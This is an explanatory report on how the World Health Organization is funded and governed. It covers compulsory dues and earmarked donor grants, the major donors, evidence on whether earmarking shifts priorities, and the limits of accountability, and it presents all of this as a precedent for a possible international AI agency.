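# The World Health Organization's funding and accountability as a precedent for an international AI agency

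## How is the WHO governed and paid for?

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for public health. Governments founded it in 1948, and almost every state belongs to it. Its constitution makes it the "directing and coordinating authority on international health work". Its staff work from a headquarters in Geneva, six regional offices and many country offices. They write health standards, track outbreaks, advise ministries and run programmes against particular diseases. The agency's income is modest. *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* (M’ikanatha and Welliver, 2021) puts its funding for 2018–19 at $5.6 billion, or 71 cents per person alive over the two years.

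Some governments and researchers want a permanent international agency for advanced AI, which might assess AI systems, set standards for them or inspect the laboratories that build them. Such an agency would need funding and accountability, and the WHO has a long record with both. Its example is instructive because all member states vote on what the WHO should do, but a much smaller group of governments, foundations and funds provides most of its money, mostly for purposes those funders choose.

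### Who decides

The WHO's member states meet each year as the World Health Assembly, where each state has one vote regardless of its size or how much it pays. According to the WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* page, the Assembly determines policy, appoints the Director-General and supervises the organisation's finances. The Executive Board, a group of 34 health specialists each appointed by a different member state, prepares the Assembly's agenda. The Director-General leads the permanent staff, called the Secretariat, which drafts the budget for the Assembly to adopt and then carries it out.

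Each WHO budget covers two years and includes both dues and grants. The states in the Assembly approve the full programme and its cost, but at that point only the dues are binding. The rest of the budget is an estimate of what donors will give, and the Secretariat then has to raise that money.

The WHO's budget has four segments, defined in its staff manual. The largest, the base budget, pays for the core programmes that the Assembly has ranked and costed in detail. The other three cover emergencies, polio, and a few research and preparedness programmes with their own oversight bodies. The amounts below come from WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) and are as of the end of March 2025, nine months before the budget period ended.

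| Segment | What it pays for | Approved for 2024–25 | Funds available by March 2025, as a share of the approved sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base budget | Core health programmes, country offices, management | $4,968 million | 92% |
| Emergency operations and appeals | Outbreaks, wars, disasters | $1,000 million | 158% |
| Polio eradication | The WHO's part of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative | $694 million | 160% |
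| Special programmes | Research on human reproduction and tropical diseases; pandemic influenza preparedness | $172 million | 114% |

The last column should be read with care because the Director-General may raise the emergency segment without a new vote, as emergencies cannot be planned two years ahead. By March 2025 the allocation had reached $2,757 million, and the emergency money in hand covered only 57% of it. The base budget cannot be raised this way, and it is the most relevant segment to the question of who steers the WHO.

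### Dues and the three kinds of voluntary contribution

Assessed contributions are the compulsory dues. According to the WHO's *Assessed contributions* page, the United Nations calculates a scale based mainly on the size of each national economy, the WHO adjusts it to fit its own membership, and the Assembly approves the result every two years. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023), a study of the organisation's accounts from 2010 to 2021, reports that the formula has eight criteria, including debt and income per head, and that there is a minimum and a maximum rate. For 2022–23 the United States owed $219.3 million, about 22,000 times the $9,970 that Belize owed, and each state had one vote.

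Dues are flexible funding, meaning that the WHO may spend them on any part of its approved programme. Voluntary contributions come from states (on top of their dues), foundations, companies, development banks and other international bodies, and they differ in how far the donor ties them. The WHO sorts them into three types on its public funding page:

- Core voluntary contributions carry no conditions. The WHO uses them exactly as it uses dues. They made up 6.6% of voluntary money in 2022–23.
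- Thematic contributions go to a broad field, such as universal health coverage, and leave the WHO free to choose the activities and staff within it. They made up 6%.
- Specified contributions are earmarked: the donor names the programme or project, and usually a date by which the WHO must spend the money. They made up 87%.

These percentages describe only voluntary money, though people often quote them as if they described the whole organisation. In its 2025 financing report, the WHO expected flexible funds to cover 42% of base financing for 2024–25, even after it had stopped counting on the American dues. Dues supplied 19 points of that, core contributions supplied 9, and the remaining 14 came indirectly from the earmarked grants.

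### One dollar of dues, one dollar of grant

The scale of assessments and the Assembly's vote determine each government's dues, so governments don't negotiate the amount with the Secretariat. Dues are payable on 1 January. Payment is compulsory, but 46 states besides the United States did not pay their 2025 dues within the year, according to the *World Health Assembly Recap* in Think Global Health, a Council on Foreign Relations publication. The Assembly's main sanction is to take away a debtor's vote. It has applied this sanction to the United States for the 2027 Assembly, according to *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* by EMPHNET, a public health network for the eastern Mediterranean.

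Once the dollar arrives, it joins the pool of flexible funds. Before each two-year period begins, the Director-General consults the heads of the regional offices and decides how much of the pool each region and the headquarters will get. Managers in those offices assign their share to work plans, and the WHO's control system stops any plan that would exceed the approved budget. About two thirds of the flexible money distributed for 2024–25 went to regional and country offices. Much of the flexible money pays staff and contractors, whose salaries are hard to fund from a grant that may end next year. The WHO had spent roughly $1 billion of flexible funds on them by March 2025. After the Assembly's vote, the government that paid the dollar has no more say over it than any other government.

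To make an earmarked contribution, a donor with a particular purpose in mind negotiates conditions with the WHO manager responsible for that field, and the two sides set them out in a detailed project. Iwunna and colleagues counted 1,300 separate agreements for voluntary contributions to the programme budget in 2021. When the money arrives, the WHO deducts an administrative charge, known as programme support costs, which goes into the flexible pool and accounts for the missing 14 points. The manager spends the rest on the agreed project and reports to the donor at the end. The donor can ask for any leftover money back. These refunds came to $25.5 million in 2024, according to WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025).

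With thematic funding, the donor picks the field, and a Resource Allocation Committee of senior managers from headquarters, regions and countries decides where in that field the money goes.

The Assembly has some say in how earmarked money is spent. Grants for the base budget pay for work inside a programme that the member states have approved, and the budget's ceilings apply to spending from grants as well as from dues. Defenders of the arrangement can fairly argue that donors are choosing among activities the states have already agreed on. But activities that donors don't choose can be left short of money, because the WHO cannot move earmarked funds to them and its flexible funds are too small to fill the gaps. In March 2025, with expected grants included, the WHO had 108% of the sum the Assembly had approved for work on universal health coverage, but 62% of the sum it had approved for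 protecting people from health emergencies.

### How the dues shrank

The founders did not plan any of this. According to Iwunna and colleagues, dues still supplied about three quarters of the WHO's revenue in the 1970s. In the early 1980s the Assembly adopted a policy of zero real growth, which let dues rise no faster than inflation. In 1993 it moved to zero nominal growth, which removed the inflation adjustment and froze total dues in cash terms.

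Under the first freeze, zero real growth, dues kept their purchasing power, so their share of the total could fall only if other income grew. For example, if an organisation gets 75 from dues and 25 from grants, grants must treble to 75 before dues fall to half of the total, and by then its income has grown by half. Something similar happened at the WHO, where voluntary contributions overtook dues by the early 1990s, about when the second freeze was only starting. The WHO kept growing, but the additional money came with donors' conditions. The second freeze, zero nominal growth, then reduced the real value of the dues. At 2% inflation, a fixed sum loses about a third of its value in twenty years.

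Part of the reason member states voted to freeze dues, the one source of income they jointly control, is that every state has one vote while dues follow national income. A majority that pays little can therefore pass a budget that a minority must pay for. A freeze protects the large payers from this, and voluntary grants let them spend more on health without giving the majority control of the extra money. This is an inference from the rules, but there is evidence that large payers thought this way. In 1985 the United States Congress passed the Kassebaum amendment, which capped American dues at 20% of a UN agency's budget unless the agency gave bigger contributors more votes on financial matters. The amendment came after the WHO's first freeze, so it cannot prove why the Assembly voted for that freeze, but it does show how strongly the largest payer felt about tying votes to contributions.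 Smaller states had a simpler reason to agree, since a freeze held down their own dues too.

Donors also like earmarking because it gives them results they can show. The lawyers Kristina Daugirdas and Gian Luca Burci interviewed 20 current and former WHO staff and found, according to Iwunna and colleagues, that donors preferred "concrete, measurable outcomes" that fit the accepted definition of development aid. A minister can more easily show a parliament the vaccines that a grant bought than a share of the salary bill in Geneva. Twenty interviews with the recipient's staff are thin evidence of donors' motives, and Iwunna and colleagues complain that hardly anyone has asked the donors themselves.

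The later decline is better documented. Iwunna and colleagues built a dataset from the WHO's published accounts and found that dues fell from 25% of the programme budget in 2010–11 to 12% in 2020–21. Over the same period, money that was neither core nor thematic rose from $2,649 million to $6,224 million. Core contributions rose from $235 million to $285 million overall but dropped to $148 million in 2016–17, so unconditional money is not always dependable. Thematic contributions grew fastest, from only $14 million to $480 million. The WHO changed its categories during the decade, so comparisons between its start and end are approximate.

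The dues' share was as low as 12% in good part also because of COVID-19, which brought in emergency grants that raised total funding without reducing the dues. Donors gave about $2.2 billion more in 2020–21 than the approved budget of $5.8 billion, and all of the extra went outside the base budget, chiefly to emergencies and polio. The Assembly has since begun raising the dues again, by 20% in each of the last two budgets (WHO, 2025).

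### Why the published shares disagree

Sources on WHO finance put the voluntary share of its funding at 75%, "more than three quarters", 80%, 83% or 88%, often without giving a date. Most of these figures are accurate for a particular period or measure.

Part of the spread comes from timing, since 75% and 88% are the first and last figures in Iwunna and colleagues' series, for 2010–11 and 2020–21. More of it comes from the choice of denominator. Dues were about $957 million every two years around 2020. That same sum is 12% of the $8.0 billion that reached the 2020–21 programme budget, 16% of the $5.8 billion that the Assembly had approved for it, and 22% of the base budget for 2022–23. The denominator can also be mislabelled. Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* gives 16% as the dues' share of the "core budget" at the start of the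 decade, but that figure fits only the whole approved budget, and the share of the base budget was higher.

The familiar 80% figure is ambiguous in another way. M'ikanatha and Welliver use it for the share of 2018–19 funding that donors earmarked, with dues and all other flexible money making up the remaining 20%. Other sources use it for all voluntary contributions, including core ones. The two shares are close only because so little voluntary money is free of conditions.

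The WHO's *Audited financial statements 2024 (A78/18)* (2025) record revenue of $3,172 million. Voluntary contributions made up $2,563 million of this, or 81%, after the WHO deducted $335 million in promised money that it doubted it would receive. Spending in 2024 was higher than revenue, at $3,763 million, because the WHO was also using up grants from earlier years. For 2025, Think Global Health reports revenue of $3.1 billion, 83% of it voluntary, and finds that only 8% of the voluntary money for the programme budget was fully flexible or thematic. The voluntary share has fallen from its pandemic peak, but the conditions on the money have not loosened.

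### Who gives the most

The WHO's schedule for 2024 lists every donor by name. Voluntary contributions to the programme budget totalled $2,856 million that year, before the deduction for doubtful debts, and these were the largest sources:

| Donor | Voluntary contributions, 2024 | Share of the total | Core or thematic money within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $447 million | 15.7% | none |
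| Gates Foundation | $321 million | 11.2% | none |
| Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | $258 million | 9.0% | $0.4 million |
| United Kingdom | $240 million | 8.4% | $189 million |
| Germany | $161 million | 5.6% | $32 million |
| European Commission | $151 million | 5.3% | none |
| European Investment Bank | $132 million | 4.6% | none |

The first five gave half of the total. The figures are from the last full year before the United States announced its withdrawal, so the top line is already out of date, but funding was also concentrated in earlier years. M’ikanatha and Welliver found that nine donors supplied over 60% of all funding, including dues, in 2018–19. The order of donors changes over time. The United States, the Gates Foundation and the United Kingdom led across 2010–21 as a whole, but Germany came first in both 2020 and 2021.

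Drug companies and their foundations provide about 1.7% of voluntary contributions to the WHO, according to Iwunna and colleagues, which is less than public argument about the WHO might suggest. Their contributions can still be large compared with those of poor states. In 2016 these donors gave $51.8 million, more than the combined voluntary contributions of the member states of Latin America, South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, eastern Europe and Central Asia.

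A ranking like this shows who signed each agreement, but the money may have come from someone else. The 2024 schedule lists $56.9 million from Pakistan, of which the French development agency provided $55.6 million. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, receives money from the Gates Foundation and from governments, so the foundation's total contribution is larger than its own entry suggests. Iwunna and colleagues did not try to trace these indirect flows, which they thought would take a forensic study.

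As the last column of the table shows, the two largest donors gave nothing that the WHO could direct for itself. The British contribution, barely half the size of the American one, made up 68% of the core voluntary money that the WHO received in 2024. The Secretariat can spend this money without a donor's instructions, but most of it that year depended on the budget decisions of a single government.

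## Do earmarked grants change what the WHO does?

Earmarked grants affect which parts of the WHO's approved programme get done. The WHO's accounts show that some programmes received nearly twice their budgets and others less than a fifth, and the conditions on the grants stop the Secretariat from moving the surplus to the underfunded programmes. It is harder to show that donors have given the WHO different priorities from those its member states would otherwise have chosen, because there is no WHO funded only by dues to compare it with. There is even less evidence that grants discourage the WHO from taking positions its donors dislike.

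### Why donors attach conditions

Political scientists often describe international organisations with a principal–agent model. A government (the principal) hands a job to an organisation (the agent) that has more staff and expertise, and the government gives up some control over how the job is done. A government that pays dues to the WHO gives up a lot of control, but one that makes an earmarked grant can use the WHO's staff and expertise and still choose the disease, country or project.

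Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) found in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* that earmarked money grew from almost nothing in 1990 to about half of international development organisations' funding in 2020. They give three reasons why donors earmarked more. After the Cold War, donor governments disagreed more about what aid was for, which made it harder to agree on a larger common budget. Donors also took on new aims, such as supporting democracy and averting migration, and their parliaments and auditors pressed them harder for results. The organisations were competing for funds, so they had good reason to accept earmarked money.

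The political scientist Erin Graham argues in *Money and multilateralism* (2015) that funding rules are part of how states govern an organisation, and that the United Nations has become "increasingly bilateral" as earmarked grants have overtaken compulsory dues. On this view, an assembly can keep all its votes and still lose much of its influence, because each earmarked grant is in effect a separate agreement between one donor and the staff. In a summary of a later book, *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, Graham adds that earmarking is hard to reverse because donors have built it into their procedures and use it in place of bilateral aid. A return to unrestricted money would probably leave the UN system with less money.

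Sridhar and Woods (2013), in *Trojan Multilateralism*, apply the argument to health. The title refers to grants that look like support for a common institution but bring one donor's aims inside it. They trace these grants to the success of "vertical" funds, which concentrate on a few diseases or on one kind of treatment. The two main examples are Gavi and the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. These funds had narrow goals and countable results, and donors began to use the WHO in a similar way. Donors had respectable reasons for doing so. A government might well earmark its money simply because it doubted that the WHO could otherwise account for it. When the British government reviewed 43 multilateral bodies in 2011, it rated only two as strong on transparency and accountability, both global funds, and it complained that the WHO had no formal disclosure policy.

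Sridhar and Woods also found limits to donors' influence. The WHO's expert panels report to the Director-General, who appoints them. The staff know more about the work than any single government. The states of each region elect the director of their regional office, and the six offices are hard to monitor from Geneva or a donor capital. A donor can therefore choose which programme grows, but has much less control over what the programme's experts conclude.

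### What the Gates Foundation paid for

The Gates Foundation's grants are the easiest to study because the foundation lists them on its website. One grant, listed in the foundation's *World Health Organization* (2025) record, provides $11.5 million over 12 months from March 2025 for vaccinators, supervisors, training and logistics in response to polio outbreaks.

Researchers at Queen Mary University of London searched more than 36,000 such entries for grants made to the WHO from 2000 to 2024 and found 640, worth $5.5 billion in total. Their paper, *Who's leading WHO?*, published in BMJ Global Health in October 2025, sorts the grants by disease, health issue and activity. The amounts below come from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, and from *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, a news report by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University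 of Minnesota.

| Purpose of the grants | Amount, 2000–2024 | Share of the $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | over 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | almost 60% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9 billion | over half |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | $296.9 million | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | $240.2 million | 4.4% |
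| Nutrition | $70.7 million | 1.3% |
| Cervical cancer | $58.5 million | 1.1% |
| Smoking | $51.8 million | 0.9% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |
| Non-communicable diseases | no sum reported | under 1% |

The categories overlap, so the rows cannot be added up. Polio and vaccines together come to $6.1 billion, which is more than the foundation gave in total, so at least $0.6 billion must appear in both rows. The overlap is probably much larger, since polio work consists largely of vaccinating children.

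The classification also affects the figure that critics find most damning, the share of under 1% for non-communicable diseases such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease. The cervical cancer grants alone exceed 1%, so the researchers must have put at least some of them in another category, perhaps because a virus causes most cervical cancer and a vaccine can prevent it. Including all the grants for cervical cancer and smoking brings the share to 2%, and adding nutrition brings it to a little over 3%. That is still very small for a group of diseases that causes 74% of deaths worldwide.

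None of this money was flexible. Kennedy and Thakrar (2024), in an earlier count covering 1998 to 2022, found that the foundation had earmarked every grant it made to the WHO. The foundation's influence also varies widely between programmes. It supplied 9.5% of the WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023, but 56.5% of the WHO's polio eradication funding in 2022–23. A tenth of the WHO's revenue is too little to let the foundation dictate the whole programme, but polio work could hardly continue in its present form without the foundation's money.

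The foundation's grants to the WHO look much like its grants to everyone else. Between 1998 and 2007, more than 97% of the foundation's global health money went to infectious diseases, according to *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*. The tilt in its WHO grants therefore reflects what it generally funds, and need not come from a plan to redirect the WHO. The foundation may not have deprived other causes of money either. *An analysis of policy and funding priorities of global actors*, a study of non-communicable disease in poorer countries, reports that these diseases received only 1.84% of the foundation's health spending in 2019, but that the foundation was still the largest funder of this work in the study, providing around 10% of the total.

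### Pockets of poverty

One donor's grants show what that donor chose to fund. Identifying the work that donors collectively left underfunded requires looking for shortfalls across the WHO's whole budget. The WHO Secretariat did this in *Rationale for an increase in assessed contributions* (2022), a paper for member states that were considering higher dues. The paper calls the underfunded areas "pockets of poverty".

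The WHO's 2020–21 programme was 99% funded overall, but the money was unevenly distributed. Headquarters had 125% of its budget and the Americas office had 75%. Headquarters had 192% of its budget for essential health services, while the Africa office had 20% of its budget for reducing health risk factors and the Americas office had 19% of its budget for detecting and responding to emergencies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO as a whole had 73% of its budget for preparing countries for health emergencies.

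The Secretariat measured the shortage by adding up the gaps in every office and for every planned result, without letting a surplus in one place cancel a gap in another. For example, if two offices each need $10 million, and one has $15 million while the other has $5 million, together they look fully funded. But if donors have tied the first office's money to its own projects, the second office is still $5 million short. Across the WHO, these gaps came to $615 million, about a tenth of the $5.8 billion budget, and slightly more than half of the shortage was in country offices.

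A field can have a surplus overall and still contain shortages. Access to essential health services had 131% of its budget, more than any other result, but also had the largest total gap, at $181 million. Within it, one line of work on strengthening countries' health systems was $75 million short, the biggest single gap in the budget. This makes the Gates figures harder to interpret. The foundation gave very little for health systems, but other donors gave a good deal, and the remaining shortage came partly from their restrictions on where and how the WHO could spend the money. The Queen Mary researchers accept that the foundation's lack of interest in a subject does no harm where others are willing to pay. A pocket of poverty appears when none of the large donors is interested.

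The $615 million figure may be too high. It relies on managers' plans to measure need, so a more ambitious plan produces a bigger gap, and the Secretariat was arguing for higher dues. But inflated plans would not explain the surpluses, which the Secretariat could have used to fill some of the gaps if the money had been flexible.

An IMF article (2014) lists a lack of unrestricted funds among the factors that hindered the WHO's response to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The article does not estimate how much faster the WHO would have responded with more flexible funding.

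### Fundraising, standards and silence

Earmarking also changes how staff spend their time. In 2020–21 the WHO's work on essential health services drew on 191 separate contributions. Staff had to negotiate, track and report on each one, and the WHO says this work fell partly on technical teams who should have been advising countries. Its paper describes specialists "mobilizing resources to pay their own and their teams' salaries". A manager in that position has a strong reason to accept a grant that does not quite fit the organisation's priorities, because refusing it may mean losing a colleague. Many grants are short, which also pushes the WHO towards short contracts and consultants. The Secretariat is well placed to know this, but it did not measure how many hours fundraising takes or how many ill-fitting grants managers have accepted.

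The WHO's list of essential medicines, which many countries use to decide what to buy, suggests how money can shape a standard without anyone dictating it. *The Political Economy of the World Health Organization Model Lists* reports that voluntary contributions made up nearly 90% of the responsible department's budget between 2015 and 2018. According to one interviewee, most of the funding now goes to prequalification, the programme that checks the quality of medicines for international buyers. Too few staff work on the list to search systematically for medicines it should include, so additions depend heavily on who applies. The study had no breakdown of spending within the department, and its account of where the money went relies on people who worked with the department.

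Daugirdas (2021), in *Funding Global Governance*, argues that earmarked money poses a particular risk to setting standards and to judging how member states behave, which may mean criticising them in public. Donors have little reason to pay for a report that embarrasses them. The risk is plausible but very hard to document, because a criticism that officials decide not to make usually leaves no trace. The WHO's own paper refers more cautiously to the "perception" of impartiality.

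The evidence of financial pressure is firmer at other organisations. Sridhar and Woods describe how, in the late 1970s, the World Bank promised not to lend to Vietnam to save a round of American contributions to the International Development Association, its fund for the poorest countries. The promise covered all of the Bank's lending, although the fund has historically accounted for only about a quarter of it. Governments do not earmark their contributions to the fund project by project. The pressure came from the United States' ability to refuse to pay, which a donor of unconditional voluntary money also has. Core voluntary contributions to the WHO therefore do more to help underfunded programmes (the "pockets of poverty") than to reduce pressure from donors.

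### Would the member states have chosen differently?

If donors distort the WHO's priorities, we should expect the money they control to go to different things from the money member states control. Stuckler, King and colleagues (2008), in *WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease*, made this comparison for the 2006–07 budget. They sorted 20 budget lines into infectious diseases, non-communicable diseases and injuries, and separated dues from voluntary contributions.

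| Source of the money, 2006–07 | Infectious diseases | Non-communicable diseases | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | 61% | 38% | about 1% |
| Voluntary contributions | 91% | 8% | about 1% |
| Whole budget | 87% | 12% | under 1% |

To calculate these shares, Stuckler and colleagues assumed that spending not tied to a particular disease was divided among diseases in the same proportions as the rest of the budget. This spending, on things such as management, health information and country offices, made up over a third of the budget. Without that assumption, the infectious-disease lines made up 56% of the whole budget, not 87%. The "infectious" category is also broad, and includes maternal health, nutrition and essential medicines. Stuckler and colleagues tried other assumptions and found the same overall pattern.

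Figures for the next budget period, 2008–09, support Stuckler and colleagues' findings. Sridhar and Woods report that 25% of dues went to infectious diseases and 8% to non-communicable ones, compared with 60% and 3.9% of voluntary money. These percentages differ greatly from the earlier ones only because Sridhar and Woods left general work as a separate category. As a share of disease-specific money alone, infectious diseases received 66% of dues and 89% of voluntary money, which is close to the earlier figures.

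So the difference between dues and grants is real, at least for those years. But it does not show that donors caused a distortion, because the WHO decides how to use its dues knowing what the donors will pay for. Suppose that the member states want $70 of every $100 to go to infectious diseases and $30 to non-communicable ones. Donors provide $75, with $70 for infectious diseases and $5 for non-communicable ones. The states can then put all $25 of their dues into non-communicable diseases and get exactly the division they wanted. A researcher who compared grants with dues would find that 93% of the grants and none of the dues went to infectious diseases, and could easily conclude that donors had distorted the programme, even though they had not changed it.

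The smaller the dues, the less the member states can offset the donors' choices. If dues fall to $10 in every $100, and donors divide the other $90 in the same proportions as before, non-communicable diseases would get only $16 even if all of the dues went to them. That is about half of what the states wanted.

There are signs that the WHO offsets earmarked grants to some extent. Immunisation and vaccine development received $14.3 million from the dues budget and $512.4 million from voluntary contributions, about 36 times as much. Member states could see that donors were already paying for vaccines, so the small sum from dues probably doesn't mean they cared little about them. In 2008–09 about 62% of dues went to general work, compared with about 33% of voluntary money, as one would expect if dues pay for what donors avoid.

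But the WHO was far from fully offsetting the donors' priorities. In 2006–07 it still put 61% of its dues into infectious diseases, although these already had most of the grants. Existing staff and offices may have left little room to move the money, or the member states may also have wanted to concentrate on infections. Stuckler and colleagues favour the second explanation because they found that health ministries, like donors, gave more weight to deaths from infection than to other deaths. The donors probably strengthened a preference that the members already had, but the comparison cannot show by how much, and it is nearly twenty years old.

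It is also not obvious that funding should follow the burden of disease, the standard Stuckler and colleagues used. They point out that an outbreak such as SARS may justify heavy spending while it is causing few deaths, because of what could happen if it spread. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* criticises the wider assumption that funding should be proportional to disease burden. Polio fits this rule poorly, because an eradication campaign has to keep spending as cases approach zero. Still, some of the mismatch is hard to defend on these grounds. In the WHO's Western Pacific region, infectious and related conditions caused about 14% of deaths but received 86% of the funding in 2004–05.

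### Extra money, and what happens when it stops

Donors can also reply that their grants came on top of the dues, and the budget figures support this. The totals that Sridhar and Woods give imply that the voluntary part of the WHO's budget rose from about $0.8 billion in 1998–99 to $3.3 billion in 2008–09, while the rest rose from $0.84 billion to $0.96 billion. Funding for polio therefore did not necessarily take money away from other programmes, such as diabetes. Heinzel and colleagues also found that earmarked money across development organisations mostly added to core funding rather than replacing it.

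Governments might have paid higher dues if they had not been able to earmark grants. The Queen Mary researchers mainly blame member states for failing to raise dues in line with the WHO's needs over four decades. Graham expects that less earmarking would mean less money, which suggests that higher dues would have replaced only part of the grants.

Extra money can also leave the organisation with costs to meet later, and polio is the clearest case. Since 1988 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that includes the WHO, UNICEF and Rotary International, has built networks of health workers and disease surveillance in Africa, the eastern Mediterranean and South-East Asia. These networks were meant to end one disease, but they also came to support routine vaccination, detection of other outbreaks and the response to COVID-19. Countries with weak health systems, and the WHO offices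 that serve them, grew to depend on donors' polio money for basic public health work.

As polio declined, the partnership began concentrating on Afghanistan and Pakistan and on outbreaks in high-risk countries, and withdrawing its support elsewhere. The WHO estimated that keeping the essential functions going would cost $322 million in 2022–23, about a third of two years' dues. It had no funding for this at the start of the period, so it used its flexible money to cover the most essential needs. The WHO told its members that in a "zero-sum environment" other areas went without money they would otherwise have received.

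This is better evidence of causation than the comparison of budget shares, because it shows how donors' past choices affected the WHO's use of money that no donor had earmarked. The WHO may well have been right to keep the networks, since the alternative was to let disease surveillance lapse in some of the poorest countries. But it faced that choice only because donors had funded the networks in the first place.

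### Do earmarked projects work less well?

This research covers where the money goes and offers little evidence on whether people's health improved. Earlier work had the same gap. In the 1990s, a team led by Patrick Vaughan reviewed the WHO's voluntary funding on behalf of three donor governments, relying mainly on budgets and audited accounts. According to Global Health Watch's *Financing the WHO*, the review did not evaluate the WHO's work in countries.

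The best evidence on how earmarking affects performance comes from organisations other than the WHO. Heinzel and colleagues compared earmarked projects with others in a sample of 7,571 that the World Bank, three regional development banks and an agricultural fund approved between 1990 and 2020. They took ratings of the quality of staff's work on each project from the organisations' own evaluations and put them on a scale from 1 to 6. The comparison allowed for differences between countries, sectors and years.

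At the World Bank, which accounts for 6,246 of the projects, earmarked projects scored about 0.07 points lower on a six-point scale, a small difference. But in a smaller sample of 3,093 projects, earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise as others. Heinzel and colleagues attribute both results to the extra reporting that donors demand, which leaves staff less time for problems on the ground.

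However, donors might choose projects that would have been difficult anyway. To account for this, Heinzel and colleagues used an indirect measure of earmarking, the share of earmarked projects among loans of the same type in the same year, which should be related to whether a project is earmarked but not to how difficult it is. This method raised the estimated loss of performance to nearly half a point. But it also implies that earmarking makes supervision around twenty times as expensive, which is hard to believe, so the simpler and smaller estimates are probably a better guide.

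The finding has other limits. Of the five organisations, only the World Bank and the African Development Bank showed a statistically significant loss. The result also did not hold when Heinzel and colleagues looked at whether projects achieved their aims instead of how well staff had done their work. Development banks also do a different job from the WHO, which writes standards and advises governments. The WHO's complaint about the paperwork from thousands of grants is consistent with the explanation, but nobody has shown that its earmarked work improves health less per dollar.

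### The case for the donors

Donors can point to large health gains. Polio cases have fallen by 99% since 1988, and two of the three wild strains of the virus have disappeared. *Polio‐philanthropy in Africa* puts the number of people saved from paralysis at about 20 million and the partnership's spending at slightly over $18 billion, which works out at roughly $900 a person. Many organisations and governments contributed, so the WHO's earmarked grants were not the only cause of these gains. But a campaign of more than thirty years against one disease needs reliable funding, and a yearly assembly of states with many other concerns might not have provided it.

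The WHO told CIDRAP that its work with the Gates Foundation had saved millions of lives, and that building capacity in one area of health could help in others, as the polio networks did during COVID-19. The WHO was unlikely to criticise one of its largest donors in public. The foundation's spokesperson said that governments had the main responsibility for funding and leading the WHO, and that the foundation hoped its own share would shrink. That position is hard to reconcile with the idea that the foundation wants to run the organisation.

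The constitutional defence of earmarked grants is that donors pay for work the Assembly has already approved. Some critics give this too little weight. The Assembly still adopts the WHO's programme and its spending ceilings, so *Health Policy Without Accountability* (Morris, Bate and Snowdon, 2026), a paper from a law and economics think tank, goes too far in claiming that earmarked funding has "severed the link" between the WHO's priorities and its member states' control.

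The Assembly's approval may not be wholly independent of donors, because donors can try to influence governments before the vote. Between 1997 and 2024 the Gates Foundation gave more than $3.5 billion to organisations in Britain, $627 million to those in France and $577 million to those in Germany, according to *The Gates Foundation’s network diplomacy in European donor countries*. Universities were the largest British recipients, so these sums are a poor measure of political influence.

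A more serious weakness of the constitutional defence is that member states can approve work without paying for it. Between 2017 and 2021 the Assembly and the Executive Board adopted 396 resolutions and decisions, at an estimated cost of $12.3 billion, without the money to carry them out. Some of that work later went into the WHO's budgets, but most of the funding for those budgets still had to come from donors. Because governments approve far more than they are willing to pay for, whoever offers a grant often decides what the WHO does first.

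## To whom does the WHO answer?

The WHO's member states can replace its Director-General, rewrite its budget and inspect its accounts, but only if a majority of them agrees. A donor can act alone by declining to renew a grant. Members of the public can read much of what the WHO publishes, but they have no direct way to change what it does.

Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *A concept in flux*, a study of cooperation in global health, describes similar elements: standards, a right to judge whether someone has met them, and sanctions for failure. Most groups with an interest in the WHO have only some of these elements.

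| Who | What they can demand | What they can do if dissatisfied | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states together | Budgets, audits, reports from the Director-General | Change the programme or budget, or refuse the Director-General a second term | They need a majority, and the Assembly meets once a year |
| One member state | The same documents, and a chance to speak | Stop its voluntary contributions, or leave | One vote in 194 |
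| Donor of an earmarked grant | A report on the project, and any money left over | Cut or end its funding | No vote, unless the donor is a state |
| Recognised non-state organisation | A seat at meetings | Publish criticism, lobby governments | No vote, and it speaks only if the chair agrees |
| Citizen | Published accounts and lists of donors | Press their own government | No direct route |

### What governments can do

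The Executive Board does most of the oversight between Assemblies. *The World Health Organization* (2021), a background paper by the staff of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the response to COVID-19, says that Board meetings have turned into "mini-assemblies". Board members used to sit as individual health experts but now speak for their governments. Other member states may speak too, and most speakers read out prepared statements while the negotiating happens outside the room. Some of the people the Panel's staff interviewed liked this openness, but others said that the Board "does not operate as a board".

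The Board's record during COVID-19 supports the second view. It met in early February 2020, days after the Director-General declared an international emergency. Its European members asked in July for a special session on the pandemic, but the Board did not hold one until 5 October. Meanwhile the Secretariat developed several initiatives outside the governing bodies' discussions, including a system for sharing virus samples.

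The Assembly's strongest means of control over the Secretariat is its choice of Director-General, on which all member states have voted since 2017. A Director-General serves five years and may seek a second term, so governments can judge the first term before granting another. But a Director-General who wants a second term also has a reason not to offend the governments that vote on it. The Independent Panel recommended a single seven-year term to make the Director-General more independent, as PBS reported. The Assembly would then lose the chance to judge a Director-General's performance by voting on a second term. A May 2022 follow-up by the Panel's co-chairs, available through Policy Commons, found no clear plan for carrying out this reform.

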